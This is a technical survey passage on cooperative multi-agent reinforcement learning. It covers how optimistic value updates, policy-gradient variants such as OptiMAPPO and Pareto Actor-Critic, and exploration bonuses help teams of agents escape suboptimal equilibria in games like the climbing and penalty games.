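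Suppose every action in a never-ending task is worth exactly 0, but each target is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. If a hysteretic learner lowers its estimates at 0.1 times the rate it raises them, an estimate q settles where 1 − q = 0.1(1 + q), at about 0.82. The next state's estimate is too high for the same reason, and the errors add up across steps. With γ = 0.99, the estimates settle at 0.82/(1 − 0.99), or about 82. The ranking of actions doesn't change if the error is the same for every action, but in practice the errors differ because agents visit some situations more than others and the noise varies.

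Zhao and colleagues observed that hysteretic deep Q-networks, which estimate values with a neural network, overestimated those values when trained on Overcooked. The game also has long chains of actions between rewards, so errors can build up over many steps.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take a different route to optimism. In their method, MaxMax Q-learning, an agent asks which next states its action could lead to if its teammates acted differently, and learns from the best of them. Two networks predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of each coordinate of the next state. The agent draws 15 samples from the range between them, adds the next state that really occurred, and uses the highest value as its target:

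max over sampled s′ of [ R(s, s′) + γ max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′) ]

Here R is a learned model of the reward, so the agent can learn from a good outcome it has rarely seen without waiting for its teammates to produce it again.

This derivation assumes that transitions are deterministic, so that differences between next states come only from the teammates' actions. It also requires that those actions can be inferred from the next state. In the climbing game, every joint action leads to the same state, so the method would have only one next state to choose from. Because the sampled range treats each coordinate separately, it can include states that no joint action produces, and such a state would inflate the target if it had a high value. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if all the sampled states are reachable, the error in the values is at most proportional to the distance between the best sampled state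 and the best reachable one.

On tasks where two agents must enter a target area together and lose reward if one enters alone, MaxMax Q-learning had the highest average return. With a penalty of 0.2 for entering alone, it averaged −15.7, compared with −19.1 for a hysteretic learner and −30.9 for an independent one. With a penalty of 0.5, the returns were −18.0, −50.1 and −60.3 respectively. The hysteretic learner failed in most runs at the higher penalty, as one would expect when the ratio between its two learning rates is fixed. MaxMax Q-learning also did best in a version of another task with random transitions, although its derivation does not cover that case.

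### Optimism in factorized values

Methods such as QMIX have access during training to the joint action that produced each reward, so they can identify a teammate's mistake without optimism. They can instead use optimism to choose which errors in their monotone fit to weight most heavily.

The optimistic variant of Weighted QMIX gives an error full weight when Q_tot is below its target and a smaller weight otherwise. This applies the hysteretic rule to a joint value. The targets come from a second network, Q*, which has no monotonicity restriction and can represent the payoff of 11 at (A, A) accurately.

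The weighting still compares Q_tot with one sampled reward at a time, so it also overestimates actions whose rewards are random. Suppose (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, and rewards below Q_tot have a weight of 0.1. The fit for that cell alone settles at 12.7, the same value a hysteretic learner reaches, even though Q* would correctly learn 7. For their comparison method, Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in matrix games and predator-prey but 0.5 in StarCraft, where it leaves little optimism.

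OVI-QMIX, from the same period, trains separate optimistic instructors and moves the agents' policies towards the instructors' policies, rather than changing the weights in the main loss. Zhang and colleagues also keep optimistic values separate in optimistic ε-greedy exploration, but they use them only to choose which actions to explore.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, each agent has a second network, f_i, and the sum of these networks' outputs is trained on the same targets as Q_tot. Errors count in full when the target is above the sum and with a small weight when it is below. Zhang and colleagues keep this weight above zero because the targets contain network errors. With probability 1 − ε, an agent takes the best action according to its ordinary values. Otherwise it samples an action from a softmax over f_i instead of choosing uniformly. The softmax starts out uniform and becomes more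 selective over the first 20,000 steps in predator-prey and 50,000 in StarCraft, so early errors do little harm. The team then plays good joint actions more often, which gives those actions more weight when Q_tot is fitted.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an increase-only estimate converges to the highest return an action can earn. After an agent has tried the action t times, the expected gap between the estimate and that return is at most (1 − cα)^t times the initial gap, where α is the learning rate and c is the probability that all the teammates play the actions needed for that return. If α = 0.1 and the agent has one teammate who chooses uniformly among three actions, a hundred tries close about 97% of the gap. With nine teammates who each choose uniformly among five actions, c is about one in two million, and halving the gap could take some 13.5 million tries. The method can therefore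 make good joint actions more frequent once the team has found them, but it has no quick way to find them.

The proof also assumes that each agent sees its own share of the reward, but in practice agents see only the total. Several ways of dividing the total are consistent with increase-only learning. In the climbing game, f_1 could be 0, 7 and 5 for the row agent's three actions, and f_2 could be 11, 0 and 0 for the column agent's. Every sum of f_1 and f_2 is at least as large as the corresponding payoff, so learning would leave these values unchanged, yet the row agent would favour B and the column agent A. Networks that start out alike probably divide the total evenly, which avoids this problem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an even division.

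In the game where penalties of −12 surround the reward of 8, QMIX with this exploration rule valued the best pair at 7.8, while plain QMIX valued it at −7.76. In predator-prey with a penalty of 4 for a lone capture attempt, it learned to hunt, and so did Weighted QMIX, though more slowly. QMIX earned no reward when it explored uniformly, added noise to its values or received a bonus for prediction errors. On six StarCraft maps, QMIX with the new rule matched or exceeded Weighted QMIX's final win rates, with five seeds per method.

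A team can also get stuck because it keeps only one candidate for the best joint action. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, ICLR 2026) shows this with a game whose payoffs change during training. At first (A, A) has a payoff of 8, (B, B) 7 and (C, C) 6. After the methods have converged, the payoffs of (A, A) and (C, C) swap. Weighted QMIX did not switch to (C, C), and plain QMIX chose the wrong joint action both before and after the swap. The swap represents exploration in a real task revealing that an action is worth more than it seemed.

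Their method, Successive Sub-value Q-learning, trains several monotone value functions in sequence. The first learns the best joint action, as in Weighted QMIX. Each later function learns from the same targets, except that the algorithm subtracts a large amount from the value of every joint action the earlier functions chose, so it learns the best remaining one. The multi-round method of Tao and colleagues also removes what it has already found, but only to improve on a single choice, whereas Successive Sub-value Q-learning keeps all its candidates.

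During training, the agents pick one of the candidates with a softmax over the candidates' Q* values, then explore around it. They must all pick the same one. If five agents chose separately among three equally likely candidates, they would agree only once in 81 attempts on average, and the rest would be the kind of mismatch that is penalized. The agents therefore exchange messages during training through a shared encoder, which estimates the softmax probabilities. After training, they use only the first function and need no messages, which makes the method easier to deploy than the multi-round one.

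Jo and colleagues averaged win rates over six hard StarCraft maps with five seeds each, and removed parts of the method to see what mattered:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.4% |
| With the exact softmax probabilities | 77.5% |
| Without the separate network Q* and its weighting | 70.6% |
| Always acting on the first function | 55.2% |
| Choosing among the candidates uniformly | 48.1% |
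| Each agent choosing its candidate separately | 46.2% |
| QMIX | 43.9% |

The optimistic weighting adds only about three points, which is less than the spread between seeds. Most of the gain comes from agents trying alternatives together. When agents choose separately, the method performs hardly better than QMIX, even though it has learned the same kind of candidates.

According to the theorem behind the method, each function picks the next-best joint action if the subtracted amount is large enough. For the first function, the one the agents use after training, this is the same guarantee as for Weighted QMIX, and the counterexample of Tao and colleagues contradicts it. The number of candidates also matters. On one map, two alternatives besides the main choice gave the best results, and three did worse.

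With a softmax temperature of 0.1, a candidate whose Q* value is 0.1 below the best is tried 37% as often as the best one, while a candidate 1 below is tried less than once for every 20,000 tries of the best. The agents therefore return to an alternative only if its Q* value is already nearly as high as that of the current choice, and that value can be accurate only if the team has played the alternative often enough.

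## Optimistic updates for policy-gradient learners

Hysteretic and lenient learners estimate action values optimistically. A policy-gradient learner makes actions more or less likely according to their advantages, so any optimism has to work through those advantages. OptiMAPPO ignores negative advantages, Pareto Actor-Critic computes advantages as if teammates always chose the best matching actions, and risk-seeking policy gradients weight outcomes exponentially so that good ones count most. The methods differ in which penalties they can overcome, how much computation they need, and how easily they mistake lucky outcomes for good actions.

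### One update in the penalty game

In the penalty game with k = −25, two agents that start by choosing at random get an average reward of −3.11, which an accurate critic would predict. Action A gives the row agent 10, 0 or −25, depending on its teammate's action, so its advantages are 13.11, 3.11 and −21.89, which average −1.89. Action B gives 0, 2 or 0, for an average advantage of 3.78. An ordinary gradient step therefore makes B more likely, which moves the team towards (B, B) and its reward of 2.

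Zhao and colleagues change one line of MAPPO, so that every negative advantage counts as zero. With that change, the PPO objective simplifies to

E[min(w, 1 + d) × max(A, 0)],

where A is the advantage, w is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the agents collected the data, and d limits how far one update can raise that ratio. In the example, the −21.89 becomes 0. A's average rises to 5.41, B's stays at 3.78, and the step now favours the two corner actions. The critic still learns the ordinary average return of the current policies, so this optimism doesn't feed back into the value estimates as it does in hysteretic deep Q-networks.

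A milder version replaces the advantage A with max(ηA, A), where η is between 0 and 1. OptiMAPPO uses η = 0, and η = 1 gives MAPPO. In the example, action A outranks action B only if η is below about 0.22.

Pareto Actor-Critic, from Christianos and colleagues, needs a critic that learns a value for every joint action. Agent i then weights its own action by

max over a_−i of Q(s, a_i, a_−i) − V(s),

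where V is the average of these maxima under agent i's policy. The row agent's actions have maxima of 10, 2 and 10, which average 7.33, so the advantages are 2.67, −5.33 and 2.67. They stay the same however the teammate currently behaves. The method assumes a no-conflict game, in which the same joint policies are best for every agent, and every shared-reward game meets this condition.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* starts from an optimistic value. It is the return the team would get if it could shift its joint policy towards better outcomes, minus a cost for moving far from the current policy. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, as the cost, this value is

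V(s) = (1/λ) log E[e^(λQ(s, a))],

where the average runs over the joint actions of the current policy. The paper writes β for λ, the strength of the risk-seeking. Each agent's gradient then weights its action by the average of e^(λQ) over its teammates' actions. With λ = 0.1, A's weight is (e^1 + e^0 + e^−2.5)/3 = 1.27 and B's is 1.07.

The table shows how each rule rates the row agent's actions. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

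| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advantage | −1.89 | 3.78 | −1.89 |
| OptiMAPPO (η = 0) | 5.41 | 3.78 | 5.41 |
| Pareto Actor-Critic | 2.67 | −5.33 | 2.67 |
| Risk-seeking weight (λ = 0.1) | 1.27 | 1.07 | 1.27 |

As λ approaches 0, the risk-seeking rule becomes the ordinary policy gradient. As λ grows, the rule ranks actions by the best reward they can bring, as Pareto Actor-Critic does. With a penalty of k = −25, the ranking changes when λ passes about 0.067. With k = −100, this threshold rises only to about 0.077, because e^(−25λ) is already small and a larger penalty can only bring that term closer to zero. A hysteretic learner, by contrast, needs a smaller ratio of learning rates as the penalty grows.

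### What clipping can and cannot escape

A single update does not determine the team's final policy. If k is below −47, even OptiMAPPO's first update favours B, because the average reward is so low that B's rewards of 0 and 2 also produce large positive advantages.

The team can still leave the centre later. Suppose both agents mostly play B, and each plays A with a small probability p. The average reward is about 2 − 4p, since each lone attempt at A reduces the team's reward by 2. B therefore has an advantage of about 4p on nearly every step. A has an advantage of about 8 when the teammate also plays A, and clipping removes the negative advantages from failed attempts, so A's average is about 8p. Because this is larger than 4p, A becomes more common whatever the value of k, as long as both agents lean towards the same corner. Without clipping, A would have an advantage of about −2 on almost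 every attempt.

By the same argument, clipping moves two agents away from the safe pair when K − L is greater than 2(L − m), where L is the reward for the safe pair, K for the better pair and m for a mismatch. In the penalty game the two sides are 8 and 4, so the agents move away. At (B, B) in the climbing game they are 4 and 74, so the agents stay. If three or more agents have to switch together, agents close to the safe equilibrium also stay there, because the better action's rating shrinks at least as fast as p² while the safe action's shrinks only as p.

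Random starting policies don't help in the climbing game either if the critic is exact. The first clipped update gives the row agent ratings of 5.96 for A, 6.63 for B and 5.11 for C, and the column agent ratings of 5.96 for A, 4.63 for B and 7.11 for C. The row agent moves towards B and the column agent towards C, and further small steps of the same rule bring them to (B, B).

Yet in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, OptiMAPPO earned 275 over 25 steps of this game, the return for playing (A, A) every time, while the standard policy-gradient methods earned at most 175. Clipping with an exact critic doesn't explain that score, so something in the practical algorithm probably contributes. One candidate is a critic that predicts more than the team currently earns. If its prediction is between 7 and 11, only (A, A) has a positive advantage.

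The other two rules have a clearer route to (A, A). In Pareto Actor-Critic, the values of the row agent's actions are 11, 7 and 5 and those of the column agent's are 11, 7 and 6, even when the team has settled on (B, B). The team can leave that pair if the critic has learned the reward for (A, A) and the agents still try A occasionally. Under the risk-seeking rule, both agents favour A in the first update when λ is above about 0.126. Once the team has settled on (B, B) and each agent explores 10% of the time, λ has to exceed about 0.84 for both to favour A.

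Such a high λ is hard to use in longer tasks, because the exponent multiplies λ by the whole return. With λ = 0.84, a return of 275 becomes e^231, a number with about 100 digits, and a few lucky episodes would dominate every average. On the paper's ball-balancing task, where returns were near 170, the largest λ tested was 0.04.

### Scores on the small games

In the penalty game, OptiMAPPO earned 250 at every k that Zhao and colleagues tried, from 0 to −100, while the standard methods fell to 50 when k was −25 or lower. This agrees with the calculation above, in which clipping lets agents drift from the centre to a corner however large the penalty is.

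Christianos and colleagues obtained a different result. In their experiments, MAPPO reached a best corner at k = −100, and so did MAA2C, a similar method without PPO's limit on policy changes. The difference may arise because they gave their actor-critic learners a large entropy bonus at the start of training and then reduced it.

We calculate that, at k = −100, a team maximising reward plus an entropy bonus stays at the centre only if the entropy weight is below about 0.4. Between 0.4 and 25, any small preference for one corner grows, because the agents try A and C often enough for each to respond to the other's preference. Christianos and colleagues mention starting weights of 0.8 and higher, which fall inside this range, while a common default of 0.01 is far below it. Entropy does not help in the same way in the climbing game, where both MAPPO and MAA2C stopped at a suboptimal joint action.

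Pareto Actor-Critic was the only method in that comparison to reach a best equilibrium in all three games, which were the two-agent climbing game, a three-agent version of it and the penalty game. Friends-QL had the most similar design. Each of its agents learns joint values and plays its part of the joint action with the highest value. It solved both climbing games, but in the penalty game its agents sometimes aimed for different best equilibria and received −100.

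Pareto Actor-Critic's update rule does not break this tie, because it rates A and C equally whatever the teammate does. Christianos and colleagues say the learned policy network settles on one corner, but they do not show how. OptiMAPPO and the risk-seeking rule break the tie because both average over the actions the teammate actually plays, so the agent rates A higher if the teammate chooses it more often than C.

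Christianos and colleagues also tested the algorithms on all 21 structurally different two-action no-conflict games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Pareto Actor-Critic and Friends-QL found the best equilibrium of every game with all five seeds. MAA2C and independent Q-learning did not find it consistently in three games, all of which resemble the stag hunt. The overall count is weak evidence of how well an algorithm escapes suboptimal equilibria, since 15 of the 21 games have only one equilibrium.

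### Results on larger tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested OptiMAPPO on 19 tasks, including the matrix games. It beat the other policy-gradient methods on 13 and matched them on the rest.

Eleven of the tasks come from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents. In Humanoid Standup, where 17 agents must work together to get a robot to its feet, OptiMAPPO's returns rose more steadily during training than those of the other methods, which swung widely. OptiMAPPO got higher returns than FACMAC, an off-policy method with a central critic, on all nine tasks where Zhao and colleagues compared the two. With six agents controlling a running robot, OptiMAPPO's average return was 6,983, compared with 3,483 for FACMAC. FACMAC ran with its default settings, so some of that gap may come from differences in tuning.

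OptiMAPPO learned more slowly than the other methods at the start of training on these robots. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which discards samples with negative advantages. They saw a smaller delay in Overcooked, where the tasks are smaller and each update has enough data.

The robot results are weak evidence that clipping solves a coordination problem. PPO-CMA, a single-agent method that Zhao and colleagues cite, also clips or mirrors negative advantages, because ordinary PPO can reduce its exploration too early in continuous control. Clipping could help a team of agents that control a robot's joints for the same reason. Training one controller for the whole robot with the same clipping would help separate the effect on exploration from any effect on coordination.

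A box-pushing task, where agents lose reward if they don't push at the same time, provides more direct evidence. OptiMAPPO earned the best possible return of 1.6, while MAPPO earned 0. On the Overcooked layout where OptiMAPPO's teams learned the faster rotation, MAPPO's results varied a lot between runs.

The amount of optimism mattered in one of the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues varied it. Returns improved steadily on the six-agent running robot as they lowered η from 0.8 to 0.2, but η = 0.8 did as well as full clipping on the Overcooked layout.

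Christianos and colleagues designed their larger tasks to contain the trap. In their version of level-based foraging, two agents earn 1 if they load a food item together and lose 0.6 if an attempt fails. By the calculation used earlier for predator-prey, trying to load is worthwhile only if the partner also tries more than 27% of the time, but a partner choosing at random among five actions tries only 20% of the time. Pareto Actor-Critic and its approximate version for larger teams were the only methods that earned clearly more than zero.

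With three agents, some food items need only two of them and others need all three. Pareto Actor-Critic earned close to the maximum of 1, while MAPPO earned about 0.6, probably because its agents failed on the items that need all three.

In Boulder Push, two agents have to push a boulder to the edge of a grid. Each joint push earns 0.1, each lone push is penalized 0.1, and finishing earns 1, so the best policy averages 1.35. Pareto Actor-Critic earned the highest final return, but its returns were negative for the first half of training because its agents kept trying and failing to push together. VDN and QMIX also learned to finish the task but kept making mistakes that lowered their returns. So many failed attempts may be unacceptable for a team that trains in the real world.

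The evidence for risk-seeking policy gradients is more limited. In the paper's gridworld, two agents each move around a ring of four positions, and the best pair of positions carries a penalty of 10 if one agent moves away. The optimistic learner spent most of its time at the best pair, unlike the risk-neutral learner. Both learners used exactly computed values, so the experiment tests the objective but not whether agents can optimize it from samples.

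The test with sampled data was a task in which two agents tilt a table together to keep a ball centred on it. Over 10 seeds, the risk-seeking learner with λ = 0.04 averaged 169.2, compared with 167.9 for a hysteretic learner and 167.1 for an ordinary decentralised Q-learner. The paper describes the improvement as consistent, but the risk-seeking learner's lead over each of the others is only about one and a half standard errors. Ordinary Q-learning came within about 1% of the best score, so this task doesn't show whether risk-seeking helps a team escape a poor equilibrium.

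### The cost of a joint critic

OptiMAPPO adds almost no computation to MAPPO. Pareto Actor-Critic, by contrast, has to find the highest value over all combinations of teammates' actions. In a team of ten agents with five actions each, every agent compares almost two million combinations in every state.

Christianos and colleagues avoid this cost in PACDCG, which approximates the joint value by a sum of one term per agent and one per pair of agents:

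Q(s, a) = Σ_i Q_i(s, a_i) + Σ_ij Q_ij(s, a_i, a_j).

The agents are nodes in a graph and exchange messages to search for the best joint action. With ten agents, five actions each, all 45 pairs connected and ten rounds of messages, the search takes roughly 34,000 operations by formula, compared with 9.8 million possible joint actions.

The approximation loses some of what made the full method work. PACDCG solved the two-agent climbing game and the penalty game but stopped at a worse equilibrium in the three-agent climbing game. Christianos and colleagues believe this happened because pairwise terms cannot represent a reward that requires three agents. In Boulder Push, PACDCG earned only slightly more than zero. It learned two StarCraft battles with seven and nine units, but these battles don't penalize failed coordination, and other methods solved them too.

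A critic that needs less compute also doesn't solve the problem of finding good joint actions. Christianos and colleagues estimate that a 20 × 20 foraging grid with ten agents could have 10^26 states, each with about a million joint actions. An agent can't be optimistic about a joint action if its critic has had no chance to learn that action's value. For this reason, they limited their many-agent experiments to tasks where the reward guides learning along the way.

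### Random rewards and random transitions

Clipping negative advantages to zero discards bad outcomes caused by chance as well as those caused by a teammate's mistakes. Suppose a single agent chooses between an action that always gives a reward of 11 and one that gives 14 or 0 with equal probability, as (B, B) does in the noisy climbing game. If the agent takes the random action with probability q, its average reward is 11 − 4q. The random action's clipped advantage averages 1.5 + 2q, since the rewards of 0 no longer count, and the steady action's is 4q. The two are equal at q = 0.75, so the agent settles on choosing the worse action three quarters of the time, and its average reward is 8 instead of 11.

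Choosing η above 3/11 (about 0.27) would fix this example. But in the penalty game with k = −25, the first update favours the corners only if η is below 0.22. No fixed η works in both cases, and hysteretic learners face the same conflict with their two learning rates. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that misleading random rewards can lead their method to a worse policy. They suggest adjusting η during training, as lenient learners adjust their optimism, but leave this to future work.

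Pareto Actor-Critic is less exposed to the problem. Its critic estimates the average reward of each joint action separately, so it learns that (B, B) is worth 7 even if any single payoff is either 14 or 0. It is optimistic only about which action the teammate will choose.

Noise in the estimates can still inflate the critic's values, as it does in Q-learning. Christianos and colleagues saw this in foraging when the critic's target was one step's reward plus the highest estimated value of the next state. The estimates rose well above the agents' actual returns, and the final returns were lower. Summing the rewards received over 2, 5 or 10 steps before adding an estimate removed the problem. Those rewards depend on what the teammates actually did, so longer targets also make the critic less optimistic.

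The risk-seeking rule is exposed only in its decentralised form, in which each agent sees its own action and the shared reward. Leaving out a constant factor, the agent updates its weight for an action by

W_i(s, a_i) ← (1 − α) W_i(s, a_i) + α e^(λr) Z(s′)^γ,

where Z(s′) is the average weight in the next state. The derivation assumes deterministic transitions. If the next state is random, the exponential gives extra weight to the lucky ones, and the agent counts luck as something the team could choose.

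Random rewards have the same effect. With λ = 0.1, an agent using this rule values a payoff of 14 or 0 at 9.3 instead of 7, and once λ exceeds about 0.215 it values the gamble above a guaranteed 11. In the noisy climbing game with a random teammate, the row agent prefers B to A at every λ, so no λ makes both agents favour A in the first update. None of the three papers has an experiment designed to test random rewards.

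### Fixed points and the end of training

Zhao and colleagues prove that the best joint policy is a fixed point of their clipped update, so a team that already plays it will keep playing it. This does not mean that a team starting elsewhere will reach it. In the climbing game, every pair of deterministic policies is a fixed point, including the pair that earns −30, because the chosen actions have an advantage of 0 and the update cannot raise the probability of the other actions above 0.

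The theorem for risk-seeking gradients is more selective. If policies are deterministic and every state can occur at the start, the points where the optimistic gradient gives no improvement are exactly the Nash equilibria, including the poor ones. At (B, B), the weight is e^(−37λ) if one agent switches to A while the other stays, and 1 if both stay, so no value of λ moves a team away from this equilibrium once its agents have stopped exploring.

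*Negotiated Reasoning*, a later paper, proves that agents avoid relative overgeneralization if their reasoning about one another meets a consistency requirement. Its algorithm has the agents negotiate a joint policy. The guarantee holds for an idealised form of learning with an entropy bonus.

Optimism can do harm if it continues after the team has approached a good equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues argue this about their own correction to the policy gradient, which accounts for how teammates will learn. A permanent correction can make learning stop at points that are not equilibria of the original game. If the correction fades once the team is in the basin of attraction of a good equilibrium, ordinary policy gradients take over, with their usual guarantee of converging to a nearby stable equilibrium.

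OptiMAPPO could do the equivalent by raising η to 1 late in training. The agent that chose the action with the random payoff three quarters of the time would then move to the steady action and earn 11. A team that had reached (A, A) in the climbing game would stay there.

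## Exploration bonuses and intrinsic rewards: what to reward

Optimistic updates favour a good joint action only after the team has played it. When many agents must choose the right actions at the same time, they may never do so by chance. Exploration bonuses and other intrinsic rewards encourage agents to explore, but whether they help a team escape a suboptimal equilibrium depends on what they reward.

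### Counting actions

The best-known count-based bonus comes from the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. After trying each option once, it picks the option with the highest

X(a) + c √(2 ln t / n(a)),

where X(a) is the average reward from option a so far, n(a) is how often the algorithm has tried it, t is the total number of choices, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is large for a rarely tried option and shrinks as the tries add up.

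Suppose each agent in the climbing game runs UCB on its own three actions. If both agents happen to try A, then B, then C, they receive 11, 7 and 5, and both prefer A. If the row agent keeps that order but the column agent tries B, then C, then A, the team receives −30 for (A, B), 6 for (B, C) and 0 for (C, A). The row agent then prefers B and the column agent prefers C.

A larger bonus doesn't solve this. Suppose it makes each agent try its actions equally often, in unrelated orders, for 900 plays. The team then plays the best pair, (A, A), about 100 times. But each agent has tried each action 300 times, so its three bonuses are equal and it chooses by average reward, which favours C when the teammate acts randomly. The bonus will make the row agent try A again from time to time. If its partner plays B whenever it doesn't play A, A's average can reach 7, the reward for (B, B), only if the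 partner plays A in at least 90% of those tries.

A single learner can keep a count and an average reward for each of the nine action pairs, so it stores the 11 for (A, A) separately from the −30 for (A, B). With c = 5, it chooses the eight pairs other than (A, A) about 70 times in the first 10,000 plays, and 26 of those plays are (B, B). Its drawback, as with any joint-action learner, is the size of its table of counts and averages.

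### Conditioning each count on earlier choices

Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count joint actions but keep one value function per agent. During training, the agents choose in a fixed order before they act simultaneously. Agent i picks the action with the highest

Q_i(τ_i, a_i) + c √(2 ln N(s, a_<i) / N(s, a_<i, a_i)),

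where τ_i is what the agent has observed and done so far, a_<i are the choices of the agents before it, and N counts how often the team has combined those choices in state s. The rule adapts an algorithm for searching game trees, with each agent's choice as one level of the tree.

In the climbing game, suppose the row agent has just chosen A, and the team has played (A, A) once and (A, B) and (A, C) eight times each. The column agent's bonus is 2.38c for A and 0.84c for each of B and C, even if it has often played A when the row agent chose other actions.

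The method also adds a bonus that shrinks as the team repeats a joint action to the team's reward, and another bonus to the estimated value of the next state. After training, the agents drop all the bonuses and act on their own values. In tasks with continuous states, a hash function groups similar states so that the algorithm can count them.

Zhao, Pan and colleagues built all the methods they compared on QMIX and ran each with five seeds. These are the average returns on five of their six tasks with sparse rewards, where most behaviour earns nothing:

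| Task | Conditional counts | EMC | QMIX | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Tag | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Sparse Spread | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Foraging, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Foraging, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Foraging, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

EMC and MAVEN are exploration methods described below. EMC did about as well as conditional counts on the sixth task, a smaller foraging map. On the first foraging task in the table, the return was 0.41 with conditional counts, 0.23 when each agent counted only its own actions, and 0.16 when the agents received a joint bonus only through the reward. On the smaller foraging map the three versions were close, at 0.71, 0.67 and 0.64 in the same order. On a hard StarCraft battle, the return was 16.0 with conditional counts and 11.0 when agents counted only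 their own actions.

They also tested the idea in a game with eight agents and three actions each. One of the 6,561 joint actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the others all give it with the same lower probability. Over 50 runs, agents with conditional counts found the best joint action quickly, while agents that counted only their own actions found it slowly. Also conditioning the agents' values on earlier choices made little difference.

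That game has no penalty when only one agent plays its part of the best joint action, so that part is always at least as good on average as the agent's other actions. In the climbing game, conditional counts make the agents try all nine action pairs, but each agent's own value for A still averages over the −30s, so A can have a lower value than the other actions.

Conditioning the values as well would help there. A column agent that learns a separate value for each of the row agent's choices will answer A with A, B with B and C with C. The row agent's averages then approach 11, 7 and 5, and it chooses A. Zhao, Pan and colleagues tested versions with conditional values on larger tasks but did not report results for the climbing game. These versions did better on some tasks and worse on others. Storing a count for every combination of state and actions can take too much memory in practice.

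### Individual and joint novelty

Like action counts, state counts can be kept for each agent or for the whole team. A bonus for individual novelty, such as 1/√N(o_i), goes to agent i and shrinks as that agent repeats observation o_i. A bonus for joint novelty, such as 1/√N(s), goes to every agent and shrinks as the team revisits state s.

Suppose two agents share a building with a left and a right room, and the team earns a reward only when agent 1 is in the left room while agent 2 is in the right one. Both agents explore the left room first, then the right. Each has now seen both rooms, so an individual bonus is the same for every arrangement and gives the agents no reason to split up. But the team has seen only two of the four arrangements, so a joint bonus is larger for the other two, in which the agents are in different rooms.

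In redundant exploration, each agent covers the same ground as its teammates, so the team sees few new combinations. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much this slows two agents in a matrix game with m joint actions. Agents that share the goal of reaching the joint action they have tried least see all m in m steps. Agents that choose at random need m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) steps on average. The difference is 9 steps versus about 25 in the climbing game, and 100 versus about 519 with ten actions per agent.

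But the number of joint actions still grows exponentially when agents share a goal. In the earlier example of five agents with five actions each, sharing a goal only halves the average search of 3,125 steps. It also doesn't correct an independent learner's averages, because trying every pair equally often gives the same averages as random play.

Joint novelty is also harder to measure. One agent on a floor of 100 squares has 100 possible positions, but two agents have 10,000 arrangements and five have 10 billion. At that scale nearly every arrangement is new, so the bonus does little to distinguish the ones that matter.

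*Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several ways of combining the agents' individual novelty estimates into a bonus. The independent bonus depends only on how new an observation is to the agent receiving it. The minimum bonus rewards an observation only to the extent that it is new to every agent. The covering bonus rewards an agent for exploring areas that are newer to it than to the average teammate, and the burrowing bonus rewards it for exploring areas that are less new to it. The leader-follower scheme gives one agent the burrowing bonus and the others the covering bonus. Independent bonuses worked poorly when agents had to spread out, but usually did better than the others when each agent had its own goal. The paper's method therefore trains policies for several bonuses at once and learns which to use from the task reward.

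Some methods use the bonus to train both the team's value and each agent's own value. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, MASER trains the team's joint value on the task reward plus all the agents' intrinsic rewards, and each agent's own value on its estimated share of the task reward plus its own intrinsic reward.

Fu, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Intrinsic-Motivation Multi-Robot Social Formation Navigation with Coordinated Exploration*, use joint novelty to train robots that move in formation among pedestrians. One network is trained to match the output of a fixed random network on the robots' joint observations, and its error N(o) is large for unfamiliar observations. The main part of their bonus rewards all the robots for an increase in novelty, max[N(o_{t+1}) − αN(o_t), 0], scaled by how new the situation is within the episode. They argue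 that this counters relative overgeneralization and report better navigation than earlier methods.

### Prediction error

EMC, from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration*, avoids measuring novelty on joint observations. It trains one value Q_i per agent on the task reward, so that the agents' values add up to the team's value. A second set of networks learns to predict those values, and the prediction error becomes the bonus:

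r_int = (1/N) Σ_i ‖Q̃_i(τ_i, ·) − Q_i(τ_i, ·)‖,

where N is the number of agents and Q̃_i is the prediction. The whole team receives this bonus. Because the Q_i learn from the shared reward, they change when teammates' behaviour changes what an action earns. The bonus therefore pays for situations where agents affect each other's results, as well as for new ones.

The bonus measures how much the value estimates are still changing, so it disappears once they settle, even if they are wrong. In the climbing game, the estimates for A can settle at a low value.

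Zheng and colleagues tested EMC on a grid where two agents start on opposite sides of a wall. The team earns 10 if both agents reach their goal squares at the same moment and loses p if only one does. When p was small, teams could also learn to win with a bonus for global or individual novelty. When p was 2, only teams trained with EMC learned to win, judging by median results over six seeds. Maps of the agents' visits suggest that the other teams failed because the global bonus spread the agents evenly over the grid, while the individual bonus drew each agent to its goal without teaching them to arrive together.

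On a predator-prey task that penalises lone captures, Weighted QMIX and QMIX with EMC both learned to hunt, while QMIX alone and MAVEN failed. EMC also keeps a table of the highest return the team has achieved from each state, and pulls the joint value towards that return. This is optimism about teammates, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may cause problems when outcomes are random. The experiments that remove the bonus and the table separately are on StarCraft maps, so we cannot tell which part solved the predator-prey task.

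Bonuses based on prediction errors can also reward noise. Zheng and colleagues added an area with random rewards to their grid. Two variants of EMC that used the errors of the value updates themselves as the bonus tended to get stuck there, while EMC did not.

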